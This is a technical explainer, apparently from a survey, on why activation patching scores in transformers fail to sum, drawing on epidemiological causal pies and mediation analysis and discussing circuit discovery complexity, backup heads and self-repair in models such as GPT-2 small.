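Network outputs are continuous, while causal pies are defined for outcomes that either occur or do not. *Sufficient Cause Interactions for Categorical and Ordinal Outcomes* (Zaidi and VanderWeele, 2021) handles outcomes with several levels by looking for pies at each level separately. In one of its examples, a single HIV mutation is enough for partial drug resistance, but full resistance requires two.

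The pies of a network likewise depend on the threshold. In the reader that averages heads A and B, each head adds 0.5 to the score. Either head is enough at a threshold of 0.25, but both are necessary at 0.75. The pies therefore suggest redundancy in the first case and synergy in the second, even though the effects add perfectly. The two thresholds match the two people in Pearce and Greenland's cohort, whose responses also averaged out to additive effects. Continuity does weaken the argument, because the existence of pies does not prove that the shares of a continuous score fail to sum. We have to look at the score itself to establish that. Mueller replies that researchers often reintroduce a yes-or-no outcome anyway by keeping only the components whose effects exceed some cutoff.

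Components can also counteract the behavior, so adding one to a sufficient set can stop the set from working. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that combines its components' outputs by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The correct output is the input x2. One component passes on x2, and two others each pass on another input, x1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the three components together give the right output. Removing any one of them breaks this circuit, so each seems indispensable, but removing both copies of x1 leaves it working.

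Such components make pies harder to use, because some slices have to be absences, such as "D is not working", and the list of pies may no longer be unique. But opposition between components does not make their effects add, so the main conclusion still holds. Epidemiologists face the same complication when an exposure prevents disease in some people.

The argument is stronger for a neural network because researchers can rerun the same input under any intervention. With two exposures there are nine kinds of pie, since a pie can require each exposure's presence, require its absence, or not depend on it. Population data supply only four average risks, so Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, calls the model non-identifiable. In a network, we can measure all four scores on the same input, which would distinguish a mixture of synergy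 and redundancy from true additivity. The obstacle is the number of combinations, which is about 10^47 for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small alone.

Rerunning the network also cannot show which of two complete pies caused the behavior. Gatto and Campbell credit the pie that a person completes first, but this rule does not distinguish between two parallel heads, because both have written to the residual stream before the downstream component uses either output.

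The most serious difference is that "absent" has no natural meaning for a component. Some people really don't smoke, but a head writes its average activation on every input only when an experimenter makes it do so. Changing this baseline can change the causal pies, just as it made the effects under the AND reader additive earlier.

Hadad and colleagues tested how well circuits hold up when the baseline changes in four small vision models. They found circuits by setting the other components to zero or to their means, then checked whether the circuits still matched the model when those components took any value that a continuous range of inputs could produce. Only 33 to 63 percent did, depending on the model and baseline. Circuits selected to pass the stricter check were about the same size. A causal pie therefore describes a network together with a baseline. Epidemiology has a milder version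 of this problem, as Levine's example of different ways to remove obesity showed. Even with a fixed baseline, the shares can still fail to sum to the whole behavior.

### The cost of finding every pie

If researchers could easily list all the pies, they could report them instead of a score for each component. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that listing them is hard in general. For a multilayer perceptron with neurons as components, deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists for one input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but no known algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the network. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

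The difficulty remains even for shallow networks and for approximate answers in any of the five senses that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Counting the minimal sufficient circuits is also intractable (#P-complete), so listing them is too, because a complete list would give the count. The list can also be very long. A behavior that needs any 10 of 20 components has 184,756 causal pies.

If the contributions of a model's parts added up, ranking the parts individually and taking the best would be a reliable way to choose a set. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the related task of finding the smallest set of input features that fixes a model's output. For a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, they showed that one can rank the features by importance and check whether the top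 k suffice. For a multilayer perceptron, where features can interact, the task is in the same harder complexity class as finding circuits that work on every input.

These are worst-case results, and a trained network might have structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it.

They also identify a more modest goal that is easy to reach, a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one component known to be indispensable, though the rest may be superfluous. If we remove a network's components one by one, in any order, the behavior must disappear at some step, and binary search can find such a step. The components left just before it form the circuit. For the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, this takes about eight tests. In the "(A and B) or C" example, the behavior survives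 removing A but disappears when we then remove C. The circuit is therefore {B, C}, in which C is indispensable and B does nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if the behavior barely changes, is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits than minimal ones. Stricter tests can also miss smaller circuits. Niels and Iván showed in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that, under the formal criteria used for the Mary and John circuit, a circuit can count as minimal even though a smaller one also meets all the criteria.

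Finding one true pie is simpler if adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass through the components, removing each one that the behavior doesn't need, then ends at a pie. The order determines which pie remains. In the example, removing A first leaves {C}, and removing C first leaves {A, B}. They also prove that the condition holds, given a technical assumption, if a circuit has to work across a range of inputs and of values for the removed components. In their small vision models, certifying a circuit against a range of replacement values took between three minutes and an hour and a half, compared with less than a second for ordinary patching.

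Their other method starts from the sets of components whose removal destroys the behavior. In the example, the smallest such sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. The smallest set that shares a member with each of them is {C}, which is also the smallest pie. Hadad and colleagues prove that this method always finds the smallest pie under the same condition. Finding that set is again NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it in practice.

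Researchers who suspect redundancy within a small group of components do not need the full list of pies. Adolfi and colleagues show that checking whether a behavior survives every combination of removals is intractable for large groups but feasible for small ones. Checking ten heads takes at most 1,023 runs per input.

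## What does activation patching measure, and why do its scores not sum?

A patching score is the difference between a model's behavior scores on two runs. Noising and denoising compare different pairs of runs, so they can give the same component very different scores. An exact formula for the gap comes from work on direct and indirect effects in epidemiology and statistics.

### Noising and denoising

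On the Mary and John task, a corrupted input could replace the names with three others, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie, so that no name occurs twice. In runs on the corrupted input, the behavior score is still the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

To noise an attention head, an experimenter runs the model on the clean input but replaces the head's output with its output on the corrupted input, as in the Colosseum example. The noising score is how much this lowers the behavior score.

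To denoise the head, the experimenter does the reverse, pasting the head's output on the clean input into a run on the corrupted input. The denoising score is how much this raises the behavior score compared with a normal corrupted run.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise searching for a circuit with a corrupted prompt that differs only slightly from the clean one. Denoising tends to detect too little and noising too much, and keeping the prompts similar reduces both problems. To confirm a circuit, they recommend using a wide range of prompts and noising every component outside the circuit at once.

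### The total effect plus or minus the interaction

For two parallel components, the interaction contrast I accounts for both ways of missing the total. The removal effect of A is v(both) − v(B), and its restoring effect is v(A) − v(neither). Subtracting the second from the first gives

v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) = I

The same subtraction for B also gives I. Adding up the two removal effects and separating out the total effect, we get

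2v(both) − v(A) − v(B) = [v(both) − v(neither)] + I = total effect + I

Each restoring effect is smaller by I, so the restoring effects sum to the total effect minus I. Under the AND reader, I is 1 and the total effect is 1, so the sums are 2 and 0, as found earlier. Under the OR reader, I is −1, and the sums are 0 and 2.

A real network has hundreds of components, but we can treat it as two by letting A be the component under study and B be everything else. The removal effect of A then exceeds its restoring effect by the interaction between A and B. To make this precise, we need to specify the state of B when we patch A.

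### Direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists face a similar question when they divide the effect of an exposure into an indirect part, which acts through an intermediate variable (a mediator), and a direct part, which does not. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that researchers cannot separate the two parts without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each person spends time both with and without the exposure.

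Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difficulty using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. To measure the indirect effect, we would have to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. But we can only find out that amount by giving them the drug, and then they are no longer untreated.

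This experiment is easy to do in a neural network. We run the model on the clean input, save a component's activation, and paste it into a run on the corrupted input. The change of input corresponds to the drug and the activation to the aspirin, so this procedure, called denoising, measures Pearl's natural indirect effect.

Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. The drug cures the patient, but its direct and indirect effects are both zero. The direct effect is zero because the drug fails if we hold aspirin at its untreated level, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin fails without the drug. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in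 which a drug activates certain proteins and then needs them to attack the disease.

### Four runs of a transformer

Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply this analysis to transformers. Consider one attention head, M, and the residual stream just after M's layer adds its heads' outputs. Let h be M's output on the clean input and h′ its output on the corrupted input, and let r and r′ be the rest of the stream on those inputs. The later layers turn the stream into a behavior score, which is f(r + h) on the clean input.

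These other routes are the component's bypass. Every component in a transformer has one, because components only add to the residual stream. The outputs of earlier layers continue around a head or an MLP layer, and a head's bypass also includes the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Patching changes h but leaves r unchanged, and later layers process the two together.

There are four possible combinations, and each is one run of the model:

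| Run | Bypass | Output of M | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | f(r + h) |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | f(r + h′) |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | f(r′ + h) |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | f(r′ + h′) |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues define four quantities from these runs:

- The natural indirect effect, NIE = f(r + h) − f(r + h′), is the noising score.
- The pure indirect effect, PIE = f(r′ + h) − f(r′ + h′), is the denoising score.
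- The pure direct effect, PDE = f(r + h′) − f(r′ + h′), is the effect of making the bypass clean while M stays corrupted.
- The mediated interaction, INT = f(r + h) − f(r′ + h) − f(r + h′) + f(r′ + h′), is the interaction contrast between M and its bypass.

The relation between noising and denoising follows by cancellation. If we add PIE to INT, the terms f(r′ + h) and f(r′ + h′) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves f(r + h) − f(r + h′). Therefore

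NIE = PIE + INT

If we also add PDE, the term f(r + h′) cancels and f(r′ + h′) remains with a minus. What is left is f(r + h) − f(r′ + h′), the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so

total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

INT is positive when a clean bypass makes M's effect larger, and negative when it makes the effect smaller. Noising includes all of INT in M's score, and denoising includes none of it. NIE and PDE sum to the total, as do PIE and the combined term PDE + INT, but only because each pairing includes all of INT in one part.

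The term "mediated interaction" comes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives its formula for a general exposure and mediator, which has the same four terms as INT. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that this quantity, which analysts often treat as a nuisance, can carry useful clinical and biological information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of INT in networks.

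The names are confusing because authors use "natural indirect effect" for both experiments. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes them by calling one effect pure and the other total.

| | Denoising score | Noising score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| Pearl | natural indirect effect | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change |
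| *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* | pure natural indirect effect | total natural indirect effect |

PIE and NIE measure a component's effect in two different contexts, and which score counts as "pure" depends on which input we treat as the reference. If we swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the noising and denoising scores trade places, apart from a change of sign, while INT stays the same. The word "pure" may therefore mislead readers into thinking that PIE is the component's own contribution and that INT contaminates the noising score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that INT inflates or deflates the estimate.

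### Head L9H9

L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. It is one of three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence on the Mary and John task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured its scores on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with corrupted prompts that replaced all the names. On average, they found

0.294 (NIE) = 2.575 (PIE) − 2.281 (the size of INT, which is negative)

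Pasting L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, which multiplies the ratio of Mary's probability to John's by about 13. Removing that output from the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which divides the ratio by about 1.3. Of the model's 144 heads, L9H9 ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising.

Both measurements are correct. L9H9 can contribute a lot to the right answer when the rest of the model is processing the wrong names, but removing it does little harm when the rest of the model has the right names. Reporting only the noising score would make the head seem minor, and reporting only the denoising score would greatly overestimate the damage from removing it.

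Other heads show the opposite pattern. L5H5, one of the earlier heads that help the name movers work, has a PIE of only 0.020, so denoising misses it almost entirely, but its INT of 1.062 brings its NIE to 1.082. The score of L9H6, another name mover, changes sign, from a PIE of 1.085 to an NIE of −0.473. Replacing scores that include INT with PIE would therefore correct L9H9's ranking but hide heads like L5H5.

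### Interaction as curvature

If f were a straight-line function of the stream, a given change in h would have the same effect whatever r was, and INT would be zero. INT therefore measures how curved f is. Let δ_M = h − h′ be the change in the component's output and δ_B = r − r′ the change in its bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the Hessian of f, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast slopes change.

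To see where the formula comes from, move between the four runs gradually. Let

g(s, t) = f(r′ + h′ + sδ_M + tδ_B)

Increasing s from 0 to 1 moves the component from corrupted to clean, and increasing t does the same for the bypass. PIE is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 with t fixed at 0, and NIE is the same change with t fixed at 1. Each is the integral of the slope of g with respect to s, so their difference, INT, is the integral of how much that slope changes as t goes from 0 to 1. This equals the integral of the mixed second derivative of g over s and t. By the chain rule, that derivative is δ_Mᵀ H δ_B at each point, where H is the Hessian at that point.

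We can check this with a one-number stream. Suppose two heads each write 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and the behavior score is x²/4, where x is the sum of their outputs. The second derivative is 1/2 everywhere and both changes are 1, so INT should be 1/2. The behavior score is 1 when both heads are clean, 0.25 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. Each head's patching score is therefore 0.75 under noising and 0.25 under denoising, a difference of 1/2. If the heads wrote 0.5 instead of 0 on the corrupted input, both changes would be half as large and INT would be a quarter as large, or 0.125.

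The formula also implies that the absolute value of INT is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature (spectral norm of the Hessian) on the parallelogram. INT is zero if the change of input leaves the component or its bypass unchanged, or if the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add, as they do when f is linear apart from a constant. INT can also be zero when none of these conditions holds, because positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another.

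Small differences between prompts therefore keep INT small. When Jesse Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in 2020, they changed one pronoun from "she" to "he" and found that the two indirect effects were nearly equal for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This also helps explain why noising and denoising rank heads almost identically on some tasks and very differently on others.

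However, choosing similar prompts can also hide relevant heads. If the corrupted prompts on the Mary and John task only swap the two names, INT nearly disappears, but so do the scores of L5H5 and three similar heads, which would then fall outside the top 26 under noising. These heads respond to a repeated name, which both prompts in such a pair contain.

INT is also mostly zero in transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into a network's weights. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the stream, so a component and its bypass are rarely inputs to the same operation. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested. Researchers use these networks to check whether methods can find a known circuit, so a method can pass many of these checks without being tested on interactions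 between a component and its bypass.

The behavior score can add nonlinearity of its own. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because it is mostly linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two components each add 2 to the logit difference regardless of the other. If the difference starts at −4, the probability of the right answer is 2 percent with neither component, 12 percent with one and 50 percent with both. The removal effects then sum to 158 percent of the total effect on the probability. If the difference starts at 0, the probabilities are 50, 88 and 98 percent, and the removal effects sum to 42 percent. Measured by probability, the components look synergistic in the first case and redundant in the second, although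 their effects on the logit difference are additive in both.

### Patching several components at once

To predict the effect of patching a whole set of components, even knowing every member's NIE, PIE and INT is not enough. Let Y(C) be the behavior score after noising all the components in a set C, so that Y(∅) is the score of the clean run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

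The first sum runs over the components M in C. The second runs over every subset T of C with at least two members, and xINT(T) is the cross-interaction of that subset. For a pair, it is

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

This is the amount by which A's removal effect grows once B is already gone, and equally the amount by which B's grows once A is gone. For a larger subset, the cross-interaction is whatever remains of the subset's joint effect after we subtract the single effects and the cross-interactions of all its smaller subsets. Written out, it is

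xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

where R runs over all subsets of T, including T itself and the empty set, and |T| is the number of components in T. To prove the theorem, we add these expressions over all the nonempty subsets of C. A single component contributes its NIE. The score Y(R) of any set between the empty set and C appears equally often with a plus and a minus, so only Y(∅) − Y(C) survives.

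The theorem is an identity that holds for any function of sets. It shows exactly what adding up single scores leaves out, but it does not predict how large the cross-interactions will be. Each NIE can also be split into PIE and INT, so the joint effect is the sum of all the PIEs, INTs and cross-interactions.

Individual effects and pairwise interactions don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose a later component reads from three heads and needs any two of them. Removing one head does nothing, so each NIE is 0. Removing any two destroys the behavior, so each of the three pairs has a cross-interaction of 1. These sum to 3, but the total effect is only 1, so the cross-interaction of all three heads must be −2. The formula gives the same number.

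The number of terms grows quickly with the number of components. Three components have four subsets of two or more, ten components have 1,013, and the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit have about 67 million. But measuring the joint effect of one set directly takes only one patched run per input.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an example from a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The behavior score is the average logit of the year endings above 32 minus the average logit of the others. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered this score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, and the difference of 0.216 is their cross-interaction. The separate effects sum to only 80 percent of the joint effect because each MLP partly makes up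 for the loss of the other.

### Two interactions with opposite signs

Redundancy gives a negative INT but a positive xINT, which is easy to misread in a paper that reports both. The signs differ because we add the two terms to different scores. We add INT to a component's denoising score to get its noising score. INT is negative when the component is redundant with its bypass, because removing the component lowers the metric less than restoring it raises the metric. We add xINT, the cross-interaction, to the sum of the separate noising scores to get the joint effect. It is positive when two components are redundant, because removing both lowers the metric by more than that sum.

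The derivation for two components gives the same result. The total effect equals the sum of their removal effects minus I, so xINT for a pair is −I, measured while all other components stay clean. INT has the same sign as I.

| | Redundancy (OR) | Synergy (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| I | negative | positive |
| INT | negative | positive |
| xINT of a pair | positive | negative |

INT also measures a different interaction from xINT. It measures how a component interacts with its whole bypass, including everything that the change of input altered upstream, while xINT measures how particular components interact in an otherwise clean run. Flipping the sign of one therefore doesn't give the other. For example, head L10H10 writes the right name much as the name movers do and has an INT of −0.368, but its cross-interaction with the three name movers together is about zero (−0.015), so its negative INT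 must come from something else.

### Components in series

The denoising score of component A equals its restoring effect, v(A alone) − v(none), when the components are parallel. If one component feeds another, the score and the restoring effect can differ completely.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted input consists of random words. Denoising the neuron fully restores the behavior, even though the head is still processing random words, because the pasted activation was computed from the head's output on the clean input. If the neuron instead had to compute its activation while the head stayed at baseline, its input would lack "Nobel"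 and the behavior would not return.

A simpler chain shows how this affects the sums. Suppose head A writes 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, a later component B copies A's number, and the behavior score is the number B writes.

| | Noising score | Denoising score | Restoring effect, v(alone) − v(none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, as a share of the total effect | 200% | 200% | 0% |

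The restoring effects fit the formula for two components, with I equal to 1. The denoising scores do not, because denoising A lets B recompute from a clean input, and denoising B pastes in a value computed from a clean A. The two experiments together therefore count the same path twice. In a chain of ten such components, each would score 100 percent in both directions.

Every step in this chain is linear. Both components have an INT of zero, since their noising and denoising scores are equal, yet the scores of A and B sum to twice the total effect. Equal noising and denoising scores therefore don't guarantee that the components' scores sum to the total effect. The overlap appears only in the cross-interaction of A and B, which is −1.

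The year-completion task contains a partial chain of this kind. The layer 2 MLP depends on the layer 0 MLP, and their cross-interaction is −0.391, so their separate removal effects sum to more than their joint effect. L9H9's denoising score of 2.575 likewise includes contributions from earlier heads such as L5H5, whose own denoising score is close to zero.

Noising does not have this problem of definition, because v(all except A) describes exactly what happens when we overwrite A and let everything later recompute. The same is true for sets. The total effect still differs, because noising every head and MLP leaves the clean token embeddings in the stream, so v(none) matches the corrupted run only if we also count those embeddings as components.

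To find out which connections matter in a series of components, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which a patch reaches only one chosen later component. In the Nobel circuit, denoising the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the behavior, although these two paths are only a cross-section of the circuit. To keep the behavior while noising everything else, an experimenter must leave the whole circuit clean, including the path from the head to the neuron.

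## How far from additive are trained networks?

The formulas for patching scores hold in any network, however large or small the interactions are. Measured interactions range from almost zero to several times the size of a head's own score. The first sign that they could be large came in 2022, when researchers found substitutes for the heads that seemed to matter most in one circuit.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

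When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, other heads took over copying the right name. The team found these backup heads only because they removed heads in groups. They labeled eight heads as backups, using a threshold on each head's effect on the logit difference after the removal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues called this selection arbitrary, and that only four of the eight behave like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to Mary and John, one attends to the first mention of John, and one attends to the second mention and writes negatively.

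In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, and they compared two measures of the layer's importance, the removal effect and the direct effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, not counting what later layers do with it.

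When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer, the logit of the top answer fell by less than the layer's direct effect for most prompts and layers. It should have fallen by at least that much, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of input. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, for example, those of layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together offset about 70 percent of the direct effect, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. The compensation was also quite regular, and at layer 23 of 32 a linear fit to the direct effect accounted for 92 percent of its variance.

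Wang and colleagues suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B, which Google DeepMind trained without dropout, also has backups, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, across a million tokens. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so replacing a helpful head's output improved the prediction.

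Part of this repair happens without any later head or MLP. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, a step called normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then

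change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Each component's effect depends on all the others because they share the divisor.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30 percent of self-repair. How often normalization contributes depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, they examined the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization divisor shrank for 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99 percent with its mean output and 100 percent with zero. Much of the remaining repair came from a small number of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts.

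### Ablating every head does less damage than ablating 26

In their June 2026 study, Vaidvanathan and colleagues also noised groups of heads on the Mary and John task, using the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for L9H9. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 drop from ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit. Ablating all the heads also caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

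The explanation lies in the other 118 heads. With the circuit intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. With the circuit already ablated, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model toward the wrong name. Their removal effect therefore drops from 1.44 to −1.08 when the circuit goes, and this drop of 2.52 is the cross-interaction between the two groups. Adding the parts gives

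4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

which equals the measured 3.68 apart from rounding.

A negative cross-interaction corresponds to a positive interaction contrast, so the two groups are synergistic. If we treat each group as one component and the effect of all 144 heads as the total, the groups' shares are as follows.

| | Removal effect | Share | Restoring effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 | 129% | 2.24 | 61% |
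| 118 other heads | 1.44 | 39% | −1.08 | −29% |
| Sum | 6.19 | 168% | 1.16 | 32% |

Depending on the measure, a researcher could correctly report that the circuit accounts for 129 percent of what the heads do, which makes the other heads look harmful, or 61 percent, which makes them look moderately useful.

### Opposite interactions within one circuit

Inside the circuit, interactions differ depending on what a head does. This table shows the sum of the single-head scores from the same experiment for each group of heads, where INT is the noising score minus the denoising score.

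| Group | Heads | Denoising scores, summed | Noising scores, summed | INT, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 4.48 | 0.20 | −4.28 |
| Backup heads | 8 | 1.07 | 0.45 | −0.62 |
| Negative name movers, which write against the right name | 2 | −2.46 | −2.08 | 0.39 |
| S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 0.56 | 3.67 | 3.11 |
| Heads that help detect the repeated name | 9 | −0.13 | 3.42 | 3.55 |
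| All circuit heads | 26 | 3.51 | 5.66 | 2.15 |

Denoising attributes nearly all of the behavior to the name movers and their backups, while noising attributes most of it to the heads that find the repeated name and pass on its position. Restoring one of these heads on a corrupted prompt has little effect because the prompt contains no repeated name, but the name movers depend on these heads when the prompt is clean.

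The 26 noising scores sum to 5.66, only 19 percent more than the 4.75 lost when all 26 heads are noised together. This fairly small error does not mean that the heads are nearly additive, because positive and negative interactions partly cancel. The interactions of all pairs and larger subsets must sum to −0.91, but those of single pairs range from at least −0.50 to +0.63.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repeated name have negative cross-interactions. These heads work in series, so losing one makes the other less useful. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. For example, removing the negative name mover L10H7 improves the logit difference by 1.25 when the S-inhibition head L8H6 is present but by only 0.62 when L8H6 is removed, because the weakened circuit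 leaves L10H7 less to oppose.

The two directions of patching also rank heads differently. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the correlation between noising and denoising is 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural or vice versa. On the Mary and John task, the correlation is 0.919 if the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, but 0.509 if the prompt uses new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names is 0.15. On the year-completion task, the correlation falls from 0.513 in GPT-2 small to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

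Rank correlations weight every head equally, so they can fall when the many heads with scores near zero change order, even though this doesn't affect any conclusion about the circuit. But noising and denoising also disagree about heads that matter, such as L8H6, which ranks first of 144 by noising and 133rd by denoising. The correlations are much lower in larger models, but this result comes from only two tasks, so it doesn't establish that larger models are generally less additive.

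### Taking over or ceasing to oppose

When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablate the name movers, three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers barely compensate, although that is their supposed role. The removal effects of these three heads, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, change by at most 0.02 after the ablation. Other heads change much more. L10H7's removal effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27, L11H2's from −0.36 to +0.24, and L10H2's from 0.05 to 0.31. Before the ablation, L10H7 and L11H2 reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so much of the apparent repair comes from the loss of that negative effect.

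*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that, in self-repair generally, the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it in the intact model, and that ablating it removes what they were responding to.

In a small linear example, a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron adds −0.7 times the head's contribution. The logit is 0.3 in the intact model and 0 without the head. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3, so by the usual measure the network has repaired 70 percent of the damage. Yet the neuron applies the same rule with or without the head, and it could not replace the head's contribution.

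To distinguish this from a backup that switches on, an experimenter has to weaken a component gradually. Ahmad and colleagues did so in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons. Setting the core to its activation on the partner statement reduced the model's total effect on the verdict by 53 to 57 percent.

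They then set the core to different doses λ, where 1 is its normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement and 0 is the midpoint. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict by overwriting it with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core at the matching dose. A backup that switches on would contribute little until the core became weak enough, and then contribute more. The contributions instead followed roughly straight lines:

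E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is how much its contribution changes per unit of dose. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. The fitted line for one such neuron in Gemma-2-9B gives a contribution of about −0.94 in the intact model, −0.22 at the midpoint, and +0.51 with the core fully swapped.

Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This proportion is not typical of whole models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also predicted the results at two intermediate doses from straight lines fitted to the other three, and the predictions accounted for 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted these results better, and the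 response flattened beyond λ = −1. So there is strong evidence that these components respond gradually, but weaker evidence that they respond exactly linearly.

The dose also helps explain why self-repair looks so noisy, because overwriting a component with its mean sets a different dose on each prompt. For the name mover L9H6, the dose fell outside the range where the straight line holds, from −1 to 1, on 40 percent of prompt pairs.

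Standing opposition still makes attributions fail to sum to the total effect. In the example with the head and the neuron, v(both) is 0.3, v(head alone) is 1, and v(neuron alone) and v(neither) are 0. The removal effects are 0.3 for the head and −0.7 for the neuron, which sum to −0.4, but the total effect is +0.3. The interaction contrast is −0.7, which counts as redundancy even though neither component can replace the other. A negative contrast between two components is therefore not enough to show that one is a backup for the other.

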